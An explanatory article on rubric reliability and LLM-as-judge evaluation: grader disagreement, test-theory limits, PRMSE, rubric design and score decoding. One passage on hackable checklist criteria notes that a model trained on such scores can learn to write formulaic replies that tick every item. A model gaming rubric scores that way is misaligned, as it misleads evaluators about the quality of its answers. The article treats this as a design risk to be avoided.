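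In a review of rubric research, Jonsson and Svingby (2007) found that rubrics can make scoring more consistent, especially if adjacent levels count as agreement. Reddy and Andrade (2010), in *A review of rubric use in higher education*, likewise concluded that rubrics can lead graders to "a relatively common interpretation" of students' work. For six-mark questions, Rhead and colleagues found exact agreement of 46% to 75% in the international literature, and agreement within one mark of 87% to 98%. This level of agreement is good enough for feedback on an essay, but less adequate for a gold standard used to compare two model judges that differ by half a mark.

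### Why physicians disagree on HealthBench

HealthBench's physicians also disagree often, although a yes-or-no checklist should be easier to apply than a history mark scheme. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case paired one response with one of 34 criteria and usually had two graders.

The physicians said yes 77% of the time. Two people who said yes at random at that rate would disagree on 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35% of cases. The physicians actually disagreed on 22.5%, so their κ is only about 0.37.

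Borgohain and Mariathas then coded each yes as 1 and each no as 0, and divided the variance of the verdicts into three parts:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 15.8% |
| Residual | 81.8% |

The physician share is level noise, which means some physicians say yes more often than others. It is small, and dropping the votes of the seven most atypical physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion share mostly means that responses meet some criteria more often than others, which isn't an error. Criteria differ much less in how often physicians disagree about them, and account for only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement.

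The 82% residual in Borgohain and Mariathas's analysis of medical grading includes any real differences between responses, because their model has no term for the individual response. If one reply clearly meets a criterion, another clearly fails it, and every physician agrees on both, that difference still goes into the residual. Borgohain and Mariathas equate the residual with pattern noise and occasion noise, but it doesn't prove that 82% of medical grading is noise.

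The disagreement rate gives a rough idea of how much of the residual is noise. The variance between physicians who grade the same case is half the average squared difference between their verdicts, or about 0.225/2 = 0.11. Disagreement within cases therefore makes up roughly 62% of the total variance of 0.18. Subtracting the 2.4% for level noise leaves about 60% for pattern and occasion noise. The remaining 22 percentage points of the residual would be real differences between responses, on which the physicians agree.

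We can't separate pattern noise from occasion noise in this data, because no physician graded the same case twice. Occasion noise could be large. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined biopsies with atypical cells and repeated their first diagnosis only 53% of the time. Since 94.1% of the cases had exactly two graders, most disagreements are ties, with no majority to suggest who was right.

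Physicians disagreed mostly on borderline responses. The disagreement rate was 1.9% where nearly all verdicts were yes, and 38.5% where fewer than half were yes. Some of this is arithmetic, because one yes and one no always produce a pass rate of 50%. When Borgohain and Mariathas left a case's own verdicts out of the quality measure, the pattern remained, but quality explained only 3% of the variation in disagreement.

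Missing information had a clearer effect on whether graders disagreed. A separate group of physicians had labelled the patient's question in 8,526 cases by the kind of uncertainty in it. The graders split on 28.0% of cases where the question lacked context or was ambiguous, 13.4% where only the medicine was uncertain, and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. The odds of a split (disputed cases divided by undisputed ones) were 2.55 times as high with missing context as with no uncertainty. When only the medicine was uncertain, they were 1.01 times as high (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25).

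One plausible explanation is that physicians can agree that a reply should admit when the evidence is unsettled, but may each assume something different when a patient doesn't mention whether she is pregnant. Writing fuller questions might therefore reduce disagreement. The comparison doesn't prove this, because questions with missing context may also have criteria that are harder to apply, such as whether the reply asked for the right details. The labels also explain only 3.4% of the variation.

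Most of the disagreement remains unexplained. A model that used the length of the response and the wording of the criterion could barely predict which cases would divide physicians (it scored 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Models that used numerical representations of the full text did no better than guessing. Evaluators therefore can't tell in advance which cases need more than one grader.

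### The limit that human error sets

Classical test theory, the standard statistical model of test scores, shows how much graders' errors lower their agreement with a perfect judge. It treats each human grade H as a true score T plus an error E. The true score is the average grade that the response would get from an unlimited number of graders. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the variances add up:

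Var(H) = Var(T) + Var(E)

If two graders' errors are also unrelated to each other, the graders have only T in common. The covariance of their grades is then Var(T), and their correlation is

r = Var(T) ÷ (Var(T) + Var(E))

Suppose r is 0.64. Setting the variance of one grader's scores to 1 makes Var(T) 0.64 and Var(E) 0.36. A perfect judge returns T for every response. Its expected correlation with one grader is

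Var(T) ÷ √(Var(T) × Var(H)) = 0.64 ÷ √(0.64 × 1) = 0.80

Averaging the two graders halves the error variance to 0.18, so the variance of their mean is 0.82. The perfect judge's correlation with the mean is 0.64 ÷ √(0.64 × 0.82), or 0.88. In general, the limit is √r for one grader and √(2r/(1 + r)) for the mean of two:

| Correlation between two graders | Perfect judge with one grader | Perfect judge with their mean |
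|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

By this calculation, a model judge can agree with a human grader more closely than two humans agree with each other, though people often treat human agreement as the upper limit. In the example, one human grader correlates with the true score at 0.80, so a judge that does the same will correlate with another human at 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. A judge that matches human agreement is therefore about as accurate as a single grader, and a more accurate judge can correlate with a human at above 0.64.

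Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, checked the effect by simulation. They generated true scores for 10,000 responses and added random errors to create human raters of varying quality. When the raters correlated at 0.65 with each other, nearly perfect scoring systems correlated with a single rater at only 0.80 on average. A system's apparent performance also depended on the quality of the raters. One set of machine scores correlated on average at 0.69 with the mean of two poor raters and at 0.86 with the mean of two good ones.

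Fixed thresholds are a problem when human graders disagree with each other. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* that evaluators generally accept a QWK above 0.70. If human graders correlate at 0.40, even a perfect judge would be expected to fall below that threshold when compared with a single grader.

The limit holds only if the graders' errors average zero, have the same variance, and are unrelated to the true scores, to each other and to the judge's errors. Real graders can easily break these conditions. For example, if both graders favour long answers, that preference raises the correlation between their grades and becomes part of T, so a judge with the same preference gets credit for it.

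A judge that shares the graders' mistakes can also look far better than it is. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the human labels are right 90% of the time. A perfect classifier agrees with 90% of the labels, but so does one that is right only 80% of the time because it repeats every human mistake and adds as many of its own.

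### PRMSE: accuracy against the true score

*Proportional reduction in mean squared error*, or PRMSE, estimates how well a judge predicts the true scores instead of the observed grades:

PRMSE = 1 − average of (f(x) − T)² ÷ Var(T)

PRMSE is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a judge that gives every response the average true score, and negative for a judge that does worse than that. Tian and colleagues cite a value of −0.62 for language models that graded short answers without task-specific examples.

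Nobody can observe T for a single response. But if each response has two grades, an evaluator can estimate both parts of the formula for the set as a whole:

1. Take half the average squared difference between the two grades. This is the error variance of one grade, and half of it is the error variance of the mean of two.
2. Subtract the error variance of the mean from the variance of the mean grades, which leaves Var(T).
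3. Subtract the same amount from the judge's mean squared error against the mean grades, which leaves its mean squared error against T.

Suppose the average squared difference between two graders is 2. The error variance is then 1 for one grade and 0.5 for the mean of the two. If the mean grades have a variance of 3.5, the variance of the true scores, Var(T), is 3.5 − 0.5 = 3.0. If the judge's mean squared error against the mean grades is 1.1, its error against the true scores is 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6. PRMSE is therefore 1 − 0.6/3.0 = 0.80. Without the correction, the same calculation gives R², the share of variance explained, as 1 − 1.1/3.5 = 0.69.

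In the simulation by Loukina and colleagues, the R² of one system ranged from 0.43 to 0.71 depending on the raters. PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82, close to the true value of 0.80. It also ranked 25 systems correctly when they were evaluated against raters of different quality. A popular alternative, which subtracts human–machine agreement from human–human agreement, ranked some nearly perfect systems below mediocre ones.

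Unlike correlation, PRMSE penalises a judge for being lenient or spreading its scores too widely. The worst simulated systems correlated at 0.71 with the true scores, but their R² against those scores was only 0.01 because their scores varied far too much. PRMSE equals the squared correlation with the true score only if the predictions are as good as the data allow, as they are in the examples in *Understanding Measurement Precision from a Regression Perspective* (2024).

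The correction needs many responses with two grades. Loukina and colleagues recommend at least 1,000, or perhaps 500 if the graders correlate above 0.65. With only 100 such responses and poor graders, some estimates came out around 1.6, although the true value can't exceed 1. The required number doesn't depend on the total, so an evaluator with 10,000 responses could grade 1,000 of them twice and the rest once. RSMTool, a software package that calculates PRMSE, accepts responses with a single grade each only if the user supplies the error variance from elsewhere.

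The double-graded responses must be a random sample, and many graders should share the work so that no one person's severity affects all the scores. Loukina and colleagues don't settle how well PRMSE works when some responses are harder to grade than others, as HealthBench's borderline cases are. And because T is an average over graders, PRMSE can't detect a mistake that all of them make.

### Is disagreement noise or opinion?

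So far, we have treated disagreement as error around a single true score. That is reasonable for some criteria. If two physicians disagree about whether a reply invented a test result, one of them has misread the conversation. A third can check the conversation, and the gold score should match what that check finds.

Using a single gold score is less reasonable when two graders disagree about whether a reply was sympathetic enough, because both may have read it carefully but have different standards. Steven Stemler, in a guide to measuring agreement between raters, notes that statistics of exact agreement assume that reasonable observers can agree exactly on how to apply a rubric's levels. If graders' standards differ, they sometimes can't, and a single gold score hides their difference of opinion.

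Resnick and colleagues suggest choosing between these views by asking whether there is an objectively correct answer, and whether it is worse to get an obvious case wrong than a close one. If there is no correct answer, or if mistakes on obvious cases are worse, they recommend scoring the judge against each grader separately and averaging the results.

For yes-or-no verdicts, comparing judges with individual physicians instead of the majority vote can change which judge looks better, because the majority vote counts a nine-to-one decision the same as a six-to-four decision. Suppose ten physicians grade two replies, and nine say yes to the first and six say yes to the second. Judge A says no to the first and yes to the second, and judge B does the opposite. Each judge matches the majority vote on one reply and not the other. But judge A agrees with 10% of the physicians on the first reply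 and 60% on the second, an average of 35%, while judge B agrees with 90% and 40%, an average of 65%.

For numerical grades and squared error, the choice matters much less. For any one response,

average of (f(x) − H)² over graders = (f(x) − mean grade)² + variance of the grades

The last term is the same for every judge, so the judges rank in the same order whether they are scored against each grader or against the graders' mean. The mean can still be misleading if the graders form two groups with different standards. Resnick and colleagues mention liberal and conservative raters who judge the tone of political content differently. If half of them give a text 1 and the other half give it 5, the gold score is 3, which nobody gave. Separate gold scores for the two groups would be more informative.

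If there is a correct answer and every mistake does the same harm, the evaluator should find that answer for at least some of the responses, as a biopsy does for a suspected tumour. Resnick and colleagues prove that, where this is impossible, no fixed panel size is guaranteed to give a judge the same score it would get against the correct answers. A single rater can even rank two classifiers correctly when a panel of three ranks them in the wrong order. The researchers think such cases are uncommon in practice.

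HealthBench's data don't settle which view fits its physicians. Their disagreement didn't increase with true medical uncertainty, which suggests that they aren't mainly divided over open medical questions, but they could still differ about tone or how much detail a patient needs. A simple test would be to give the same physicians the same cases again a few weeks later. Physicians who repeat their verdicts probably hold a different opinion from their colleagues, and any who change them are adding noise.

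The exam boards face the same question. Rhead and colleagues accept that some answers have more than one legitimate mark, and that students' chances of getting a legitimate grade are therefore somewhat better than the published probabilities. They can't calculate how much better, because the boards' systems store only one agreed mark for each seed.

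## Writing a rubric that graders apply alike

Some disagreement between graders comes from the rubric. If a criterion is "the reply is helpful", two careful physicians can read it differently, and averaging their grades won't show which reading the rubric's author meant. The author can decide whether to supply a reference answer, how many separate scores to ask for, how many levels to define, and how much to explain. Researchers have tested these choices mostly on model judges, by changing the rubric and checking whether the judges' scores move closer to each other or to existing human grades. There is much less evidence on whether the same changes help human graders.

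### Supplying a reference answer

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, used 24 open-ended questions in eight subjects from three Taiwanese national examinations. Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered them at low, medium and high reasoning effort, producing six answer sheets. Lin added an empty sheet and a sheet of official answers. Each of the same six configurations then graded all eight sheets three times, giving 3,456 verdicts.

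With the full rubric, the choice of judge hardly affected the grades. ICC(2,1) was 0.92 on the model-written sheets, and differences between judges accounted for 0.2% of the variance in scores. Larger and more expensive models gave nearly the same grades. The judges gave every empty answer zero and the official answers 99% of full marks on average.

To find out which part of the rubric was responsible, Lin had the six judges grade twelve of the questions again, once with only the official answer and once with no guidance at all:

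| What the judge received | ICC(2,1) | Change in average score (share of full marks) | Spread between answers, compared with the full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official answer, criteria and levels | 0.880 | – | 100% |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | +0.016 | 114% |
| Neither | 0.628 | +0.074 | 68% |

(The last column is the median of the five questions on which the answers differed enough to compare.)

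Removing the criteria and levels did not measurably change reliability. Also removing the official answer made the judges less consistent and more generous. They could still separate strong from weak answers to a mathematics question and a civics question, which they could work out for themselves. But on questions they could check only against the official answer, the spread in scores fell to about a third of what it had been.

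This result applies to questions with a known answer. Nine of the twelve questions had an official answer. The other three were essays, so removing their criteria left the judge with only the question. The six models' essay scores differed by at most 4% of full marks under every condition, so the study can't show whether criteria help with essays. No human graded any of the answers, so the ICCs measure agreement between models. Each reduced rubric also had only one round of grading.

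On the study's six questions with no published rubric, the judges differed by 0.080 of full marks on a typical answer, compared with 0.085 and 0.092 on questions with detailed rubrics. The ICC on those six questions was only 0.47 because the six answers to each question got almost the same score, an effect called range restriction. The low ICC therefore doesn't show that judges need a rubric.

Lin also concludes that one judge is enough, since ICC(2,1) was 0.92 for panels of both two and six judges. That doesn't follow, because ICC(2,1) measures the reliability of a single judge's score, whatever the panel size. Averaging the scores of six such judges would raise reliability to about 0.99. One judge may still be enough in practice, since 0.92 leaves little room for improvement.

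Many tasks have no official answer, but a strong model can write one. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), 11 open-source models acted as judges and chose the better of two responses. On average, two judges made the same choice 76.6% of the time without a reference answer and 81.4% with one. Extra references improved accuracy only slightly, from 81.4% with one to 82.3% when the judges voted using five.

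A reference answer shows what a complete response contains, but it may not settle how much an incomplete one is worth. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three Thai bar examiners grade the same 15 responses using the same official answers and grading regulation. Their agreement (Krippendorff's α) was 0.75 on the ten responses to two of the questions, but −0.34 on the five responses to the third.

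Some of those five reached the right conclusion about a company director's authority without citing the section of law that decides the matter. The regulation allows 0 to 1 point for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 to 8 points for one with good reasoning, but it has no rule for a missing citation. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points, and the third gave them 1 or 2. One more sentence in the regulation would probably have led the examiners to give similar scores, but the Bar Council would first have to decide which of the two readings it wants.

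### One overall score or several

Breaking a judgment into parts should make it easier. Huynh and colleagues tested whether it also brings model judges closer to human graders. They used essays from three ASAP prompts, with both holistic and analytic grades, and 250 responses to instructions such as a request for two tables about geology with strict word limits. Three experts had given each of these instruction responses an overall score from 1 to 5 and answered yes-or-no questions about it.

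Two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, then graded the same work. They used the holistic rubric and three versions of the analytic one: all criteria in one prompt, a separate prompt for each criterion, and an "edited" version with separate prompts, three graded examples and extra context. The table gives Kendall's τ between each model's grades and those of the people who had used the same type of rubric. For essays, the analytic figures are averages over four or five criteria.

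| Task | Judge | Holistic | Analytic, one prompt | Analytic, separate prompts | Analytic, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay prompt 1 | GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| | Llama | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Essay prompt 4 | GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| | Llama | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Essay prompt 6 | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| | Llama | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
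| Instructions | GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| | Llama | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

Splitting the judgment into separate criteria mostly didn't help. The holistic scores had the highest τ in every row except GPT-4o on essay prompt 1. Huynh and colleagues attribute this exception to the complexity of that prompt's holistic rubric. It has six levels, and the grader must weigh elaboration, organisation, fluency and awareness of the audience all at once, so separate criteria may be easier to apply.

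Llama's results don't fit this explanation. On the same prompt, its holistic τ was 0.58, while its τ on any single criterion was at most 0.56 in every version. The effect of complexity is hard to isolate with only three essay prompts, which also differ in topic and scale.

The instruction data allow a fairer comparison, because the same experts used both rubrics on the same responses. The holistic scores showed higher agreement there too. One possible reason is that the analytic score is the share of yes answers, so a trivial requirement counts as much as a vital one. An evaluator may still want an analytic rubric to find out what is wrong with a response, but shouldn't assume it will make the judge agree better with people.

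### The number of levels

Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, asked Qwen 2.5-72B to grade short science answers from SciEntsBank, whose expert labels come in several versions. With two labels, correct and incorrect, the model matched the experts 76% of the time (κ = 0.51). With five, it matched them 57% of the time (κ = 0.34). Since κ corrects for chance agreement and also fell, fewer lucky matches don't explain the whole drop. But the five labels are categories such as "contradictory" and "irrelevant", so results might differ for a rubric with five levels of quality.

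Two benchmarks for AI agents that write research reports, *ResearchRubrics* (2025) and *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), have looked at partial credit. In both, a model judge marks each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Both report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the possible verdicts. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1.

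| Benchmark | Judge | Macro-F1, two verdicts | Macro-F1, three verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ResearchRubrics* | Three judges, three agents | 0.72–0.76 | 0.53–0.57 |
| *DRBench Pro* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| | Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.84 | 0.72 |

These figures show that people and judges often disagree about partial credit, but they don't show that a judge decides better when it has only two options. Neither team asked the judges for yes-or-no verdicts. They collected three-way verdicts and then counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", which removed every disagreement between those two verdicts. Macro-F1 also starts from a lower base with three verdicts, because random guessing would score about 0.33 if the three were equally common, compared with 0.5 for two.

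In *ResearchRubrics*, dropping partial credit lowered the scores of the three research agents by 6 to 8 percentage points but did not change their order. That benchmark has about 26 criteria per task, and 26 equally weighted yes-or-no verdicts can produce 27 different totals. A rubric with a single holistic score has no other verdicts to add up, so its scale needs enough levels to separate a good response from an excellent one.

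### Examples and context

In Huynh and colleagues' edited rubrics, the three examples were essays with high, medium and low scores. The context described how a committee had chosen such examples and included guidance that students should get credit for what they had written, even if the essay was unfinished. Because the edited rubrics combined the examples with the context, the study can't show how much each contributed.

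Compared with plain separate prompts, the additions raised GPT-4o's τ significantly on all 13 essay criteria. Llama's τ rose significantly on two, fell significantly on three, and showed no clear change on the other eight. On word choice in prompt 1, GPT-4o's τ rose from 0.45 to 0.55, while Llama's fell from 0.55 to 0.51. On that prompt as a whole, the additions only brought GPT-4o to the level Llama had reached without them.

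More graded examples aren't always better. The original holistic rubrics came with 10 to 18 graded essays, and Huynh and colleagues also tried them with three. With three, GPT-4o's τ fell from 0.44 to 0.39 on prompt 1 and by less than 0.01 on prompt 4, but rose from 0.63 to 0.64 on prompt 6. Llama also improved slightly on prompt 6 and hardly changed on the others. The examples for prompts 1 and 4 explained the scores, while those for prompt 6 didn't, so the explanations may be more useful than the essays themselves.

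Examples also seem to work better when they come from the same task as the response being graded. The essay examples answered the same prompt as the essay being graded. The examples for the yes-or-no questions about instructions came from other instructions with other questions, and neither judge's τ changed significantly.

An example can also go inside a criterion. *ResearchRubrics* tested criteria that included a short list of examples in brackets, such as the name of a relevant study or policy. Macro-F1 rose by 1 to 3 points when the judge had two verdicts to choose from and by 3 to 4 points when it had three. The gain is modest, but the author only has to add a few words. The author should make clear that other answers count too, or a strict judge may treat the list as complete.

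All these effects are small compared with that of how clear-cut the responses are. When all three experts gave a response the same overall score, GPT-4o's holistic τ was 0.79. It was 0.56 when two agreed and 0.22 when all three differed. Some of this gap comes from noisier gold scores, which changing the judge's prompt cannot fix.

### Wording

If a rubric uses words like "natural" or "relevant", each grader has to decide what they mean. *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026) describes software that plays a patient so that medical students can practise for clinical exams. Pairs of annotators rated 12 of its dialogues from 1 to 5, and their intraclass correlations (ICCs) were 0.13 for naturalness, −0.13 for fluency and −0.04 for coherence. When a model judge and human evaluators scored 67 dialogues on the exam's checklist, their ICC was 0.41 overall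 and 0.85 on the stations where the student only had to deal with the patient.

The checklist seems easier to apply, but these figures come from different graders scoring different dialogues. If the 12 dialogues were about equally fluent, range restriction may also have lowered the ICCs. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025), a study of university essays, found a similar weakness with criteria that depend on knowing the context. Its model judges had almost no agreement with each other on "pertinence" and "feasibility".

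*Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) requires the experts who write its criteria to ensure that no two penalise the same error and that together they cover everything a perfect response needs. The experts also split any criterion that joins several conditions with "and". Without that rule, graders could disagree on a criterion such as "explains why insulin is needed and when to check blood sugar" when a reply does only one of these. One might say yes because the main point is there, and another might say no because the reply is incomplete.

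A criterion's wording may also influence a model judge regardless of the response. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a program that saw only the text of each criterion predicted the judge's verdicts better than chance, both on HealthBench and on the criteria from *ResearchRubrics*. The paper presents this as a warning about wording, not as proof of cause and effect. The explanation could also be harmless, since some criteria are harder to meet and the program could have learned which ones are usually judged unmet. Physicians' verdicts on HealthBench vary by criterion too. A better test would be to reword a criterion without changing its meaning and count how many verdicts change.

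*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying the rubric clauses on which model judges disagreed made the judges agree more with each other, but not with people.

### One prompt per criterion or one for all

When a judge scores several criteria in one prompt, an early impression may influence the remaining scores, as in the halo effect in human grading. Huynh and colleagues found the largest difference between one prompt and separate prompts on the yes-or-no questions about instructions, where separate prompts raised τ from 0.17 to 0.46 for GPT-4o and from 0.17 to 0.45 for Llama. When all the questions were in one prompt, the judges strongly favoured yes.

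The essay results were less consistent. For Llama, separate prompts were significantly better on 11 of the 13 criteria and made no clear difference on the other two. For GPT-4o, they were significantly better on six and significantly worse on four. On the content of prompt 6 essays, separate prompts lowered GPT-4o's τ from 0.65 to 0.61 but raised Llama's from 0.65 to 0.68.

The order of the criteria may have played a part. When a single prompt covered all four criteria for essay prompt 4, GPT-4o's τ was 0.70 on the first criterion, content, and 0.60 on the third, language. When each criterion had its own prompt, so that order couldn't matter, language was still the hardest, but the gap was about half as large (0.67 against 0.63). The judge therefore seems to have done worse on language when it came after other criteria.

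Giving each checklist criterion its own prompt is the safer default, but a task with 26 criteria then needs 26 calls to the judge, each containing the whole response. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), an evaluation tool for organisations, adopted one criterion per prompt for users' own rubrics after experiments with 14 hand-labelled criteria. For essays, it makes sense to try both separate and combined prompts with the judge that will do the grading.

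### Rubrics that models write

Writing 26 criteria for every task is slow, so evaluators often have a model do it. *ResearchRubrics* tested a limited form of this, in which a model added qualifiers and examples to criteria that experts had written. When graders had two verdicts to choose from, macro-F1 fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56, which is not far above guessing.

This probably happened because the expansion changed the meaning of the criteria, so a judge that faithfully applied the new text would disagree with experts who had the original in mind. Automatic rewriting may work better under other conditions. *Project Kaleidoscope* also has a model rewrite users' criteria, but it checks every judge against a set of human labels before letting it vote.

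Rubrics that a model writes from scratch have also done worse than human ones in some tests. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment with 1,147 pairs of responses in which replacing model-written rubrics with human-written ones improved judges' accuracy by 27% on average. The researchers selected the pairs for their difficulty, so the gain on ordinary responses could be smaller.

In *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026), five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, each wrote five to eight criteria for four kinds of text. Most of the criteria matched those human researchers had used for the same data. The average match ranged from 59% to 94%, depending on the model and whether it had seen examples.

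The researchers then had other models apply the rubrics that GPT-4o and Llama had written. For casual dialogue, the ICCs between judges ranged from 0.73 to 0.81 with Llama's criteria and from 0.40 (for creativity) to 0.78 with GPT-4o's. For summaries of biomedical papers, the ICC was below 0.20 for every criterion from both models.

Like the model-written rubrics, the human-written ones did poorly on the biomedical summaries. When the models applied the human criteria, their scores correlated with human scores at about 0.8 for dialogue and between −0.09 and 0.30 for the summaries. The models probably lacked the knowledge to grade such summaries with any rubric.

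Siro and colleagues had models score the same texts with and without examples in the prompt. By their tables, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.71 on average when the models used their own criteria and at 0.76 when they used human ones. These consistency figures don't support the paper's conclusion that models apply their own criteria more effectively than human ones.

Model-written criteria can work well when each one states a narrow fact. For *DRBench Pro*, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 44,102 criteria, each requiring a report to cover one Wikipedia-documented relationship between two topics. Human reviewers and the best judge agreed on these at a macro-F1 of 0.89. But which model writes the criteria may affect the results. When Huang and colleagues rebuilt ten tasks with another company's model, Kimi K2.6, Claude Opus 5's lead over Grok 4.5 shrank from 5.6 percentage points to 2.6. Ten tasks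 are too few to tell whether Claude's criteria favoured Claude's reports.

A model isn't a reliable reviewer of rubrics either. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) planted one of eight kinds of fault in copies of 60 expert-written rubrics and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name it. The model was right 57% of the time. It recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound, so an author who asked it for faults would get many false alarms.

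### Making a vague criterion checkable

Suppose the rubric for the reply about insulin includes the criterion "responds well to the patient's worries", scored from 1 to 5. The grader has to decide which worries count, what a good response to them would be, and what separates a 3 from a 4. An author could replace it with four yes-or-no criteria:

- The reply acknowledges that the patient is afraid of needles.
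- It mentions that modern insulin needles are short and fine.
- It names at least two warning symptoms of low blood sugar.
- It explains what to do if these symptoms appear.

A grader can check each one by looking for a sentence in the reply. Suppose two physicians grade three replies both ways. Reply A is warm and thorough. Reply B covers all four points in a few stock phrases. Reply C acknowledges the fear, asks what frightens the patient about needles and suggests a practice injection with a nurse, but covers none of the other points.

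| Reply | Vague criterion, physician 1 | Vague criterion, physician 2 | Checklist, both physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 4 of 4 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 4 of 4 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 1 of 4 |

The two physicians never give the same score on the vague criterion, but they agree completely on the checklist. The checklist scores are therefore more reliable, but they are also less valid. They rank B above C, although both physicians thought C dealt with the patient's worries better, and they are the same for A and B.

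Aich and colleagues list nine ways a rubric can fail, and two of them fit this example. The needle criterion is *rigid*, because it rejects a reply that helps with the fear in another way. The full rubric is *hackable*, because a reply can meet every item without having the quality the items are meant to measure. Hackable criteria are especially risky when developers train a model on the scores, because the model can learn to produce replies like B.

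The author can recover some of what the checklist misses by widening a criterion. Both B and C would get credit under "Offers a practical way to make injections less frightening, such as finer needles or practice with a nurse." But graders would again disagree somewhat, because they would have to decide what counts as practical. The author could instead keep one overall score beside the checklist and look closely at replies where the two differ.

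To find out how much a checklist leaves out, an author can have experts give some responses an overall score and also answer the checklist's yes-or-no questions about them. When experts did both for the responses to instructions in Huynh and colleagues' data, their overall scores and their checklist answers had a τ of only about 0.54. Ties and careless mistakes probably explain some of the disagreement, but a checklist can evidently rank responses quite differently from the same experts' overall scores, even when each question is easy to answer.

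A rubric's point values need the same check as its wording, because a checklist that lets points on some criteria make up for failures on others can give a high score to a reply that misses a safety requirement. *ResearchRubrics* deals with this by separating mandatory criteria, worth 4 or 5 points, from optional ones, worth up to 3.

Even experts may misjudge how many points a criterion deserves. Aich and colleagues had GPT-5.5 play a panel of five experts and judge how essential each criterion was. In 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics, criteria with more points tended to be the ones the panel considered less essential. The model may be the one that is wrong in those cases, but such a panel is still a cheap way to find rubrics that a human expert should recheck.

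## Getting a numerical score from a language model

A language model judge predicts text one token at a time (a token is a word, part of a word or a digit). Even with a clear rubric, the evaluator has to decide how to turn those predictions into a score. Two evaluators who do this differently can get different scores from the same judge, rubric and response.

### From prompt to score

Grading one response takes up to four steps:

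1. The evaluator gives the judge a prompt with the grading instructions, the rubric, the response and perhaps a reference answer.
2. The judge may write out its reasoning about the response.
3. Where the score belongs, the model assigns a probability to every token it knows. The evaluator's software picks out the tokens for the permitted scores, such as 1 to 5.
4. A *decision rule* turns these probabilities into one number.

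The software has to find where the reasoning ends and the score begins. *TRACT* trains the judge to end its reasoning with a fixed phrase, "So the overall score is". If the judge gives some probability to tokens that aren't scores, the software can rescale the probabilities of the score tokens to add up to 1. Wide scales are harder because a score such as 85 may take more than one token. Zhang and colleagues suggest mapping a scale of 1 to 100 onto 0 to 9 for the judge and converting its predictions back.

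Many evaluators use the number the judge writes, without looking at the probabilities. This is also a decision rule, and its result depends on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are. At temperature zero, the judge writes the most likely score, while at higher temperatures it draws a score at random from the distribution.

### Matching the rule to the error measure

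Suppose a judge assigns probabilities of 0.30, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.40 to the scores 1 through 5. This could happen with an essay that is either excellent or off topic, depending on how one reads the question. If we treat these as the probabilities of the unknown gold score, the best score to report depends on how the evaluator measures error.

Exact match, as before, favours the most likely score, or *mode*, which is 5 here.

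Squared error again favours the mean, because the expected error splits into two parts:

expected (y − v)² = variance of y + (mean of y − v)²

Only the second part depends on v, and it is zero when v is the mean. Here the mean is 0.30 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.10 × 3 + 0.10 × 4 + 0.40 × 5 = 3.2.

For absolute error, the best choice of v is the *median*. Raising v slightly moves it closer to every possible gold score above it and away from every one below, so raising v reduces the expected error as long as more than half of the probability lies above it. In the example, half of the probability lies on 1 to 3 and half on 4 and 5, so any number from 3 to 4 is a median.

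| Reported score | Chance of an exact match | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (mode) | 40% | 1.80 | 6.20 |
| 3 (a median) | 10% | 1.60 | 3.00 |
| 3.2 (mean) | 0% | 1.60 | 2.96 |

Reporting the mode more than doubles the expected squared error. If an evaluator needs a whole number, reporting 3 adds little error, even though the judge assigns 3 a probability below one half.

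The mean is also the right choice for Pearson's r. Zhang and colleagues prove this, and the argument is short. Let μ be the average gold score given everything the judge knows about a response. Any prediction f based on that knowledge has the same covariance with y as with μ, so

correlation of f with y = (correlation of f with μ) × (SD of μ ÷ SD of y)

The second factor is fixed, and the first reaches its maximum of 1 when f is an increasing linear function of μ, such as μ itself.

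### What the rule gains in practice

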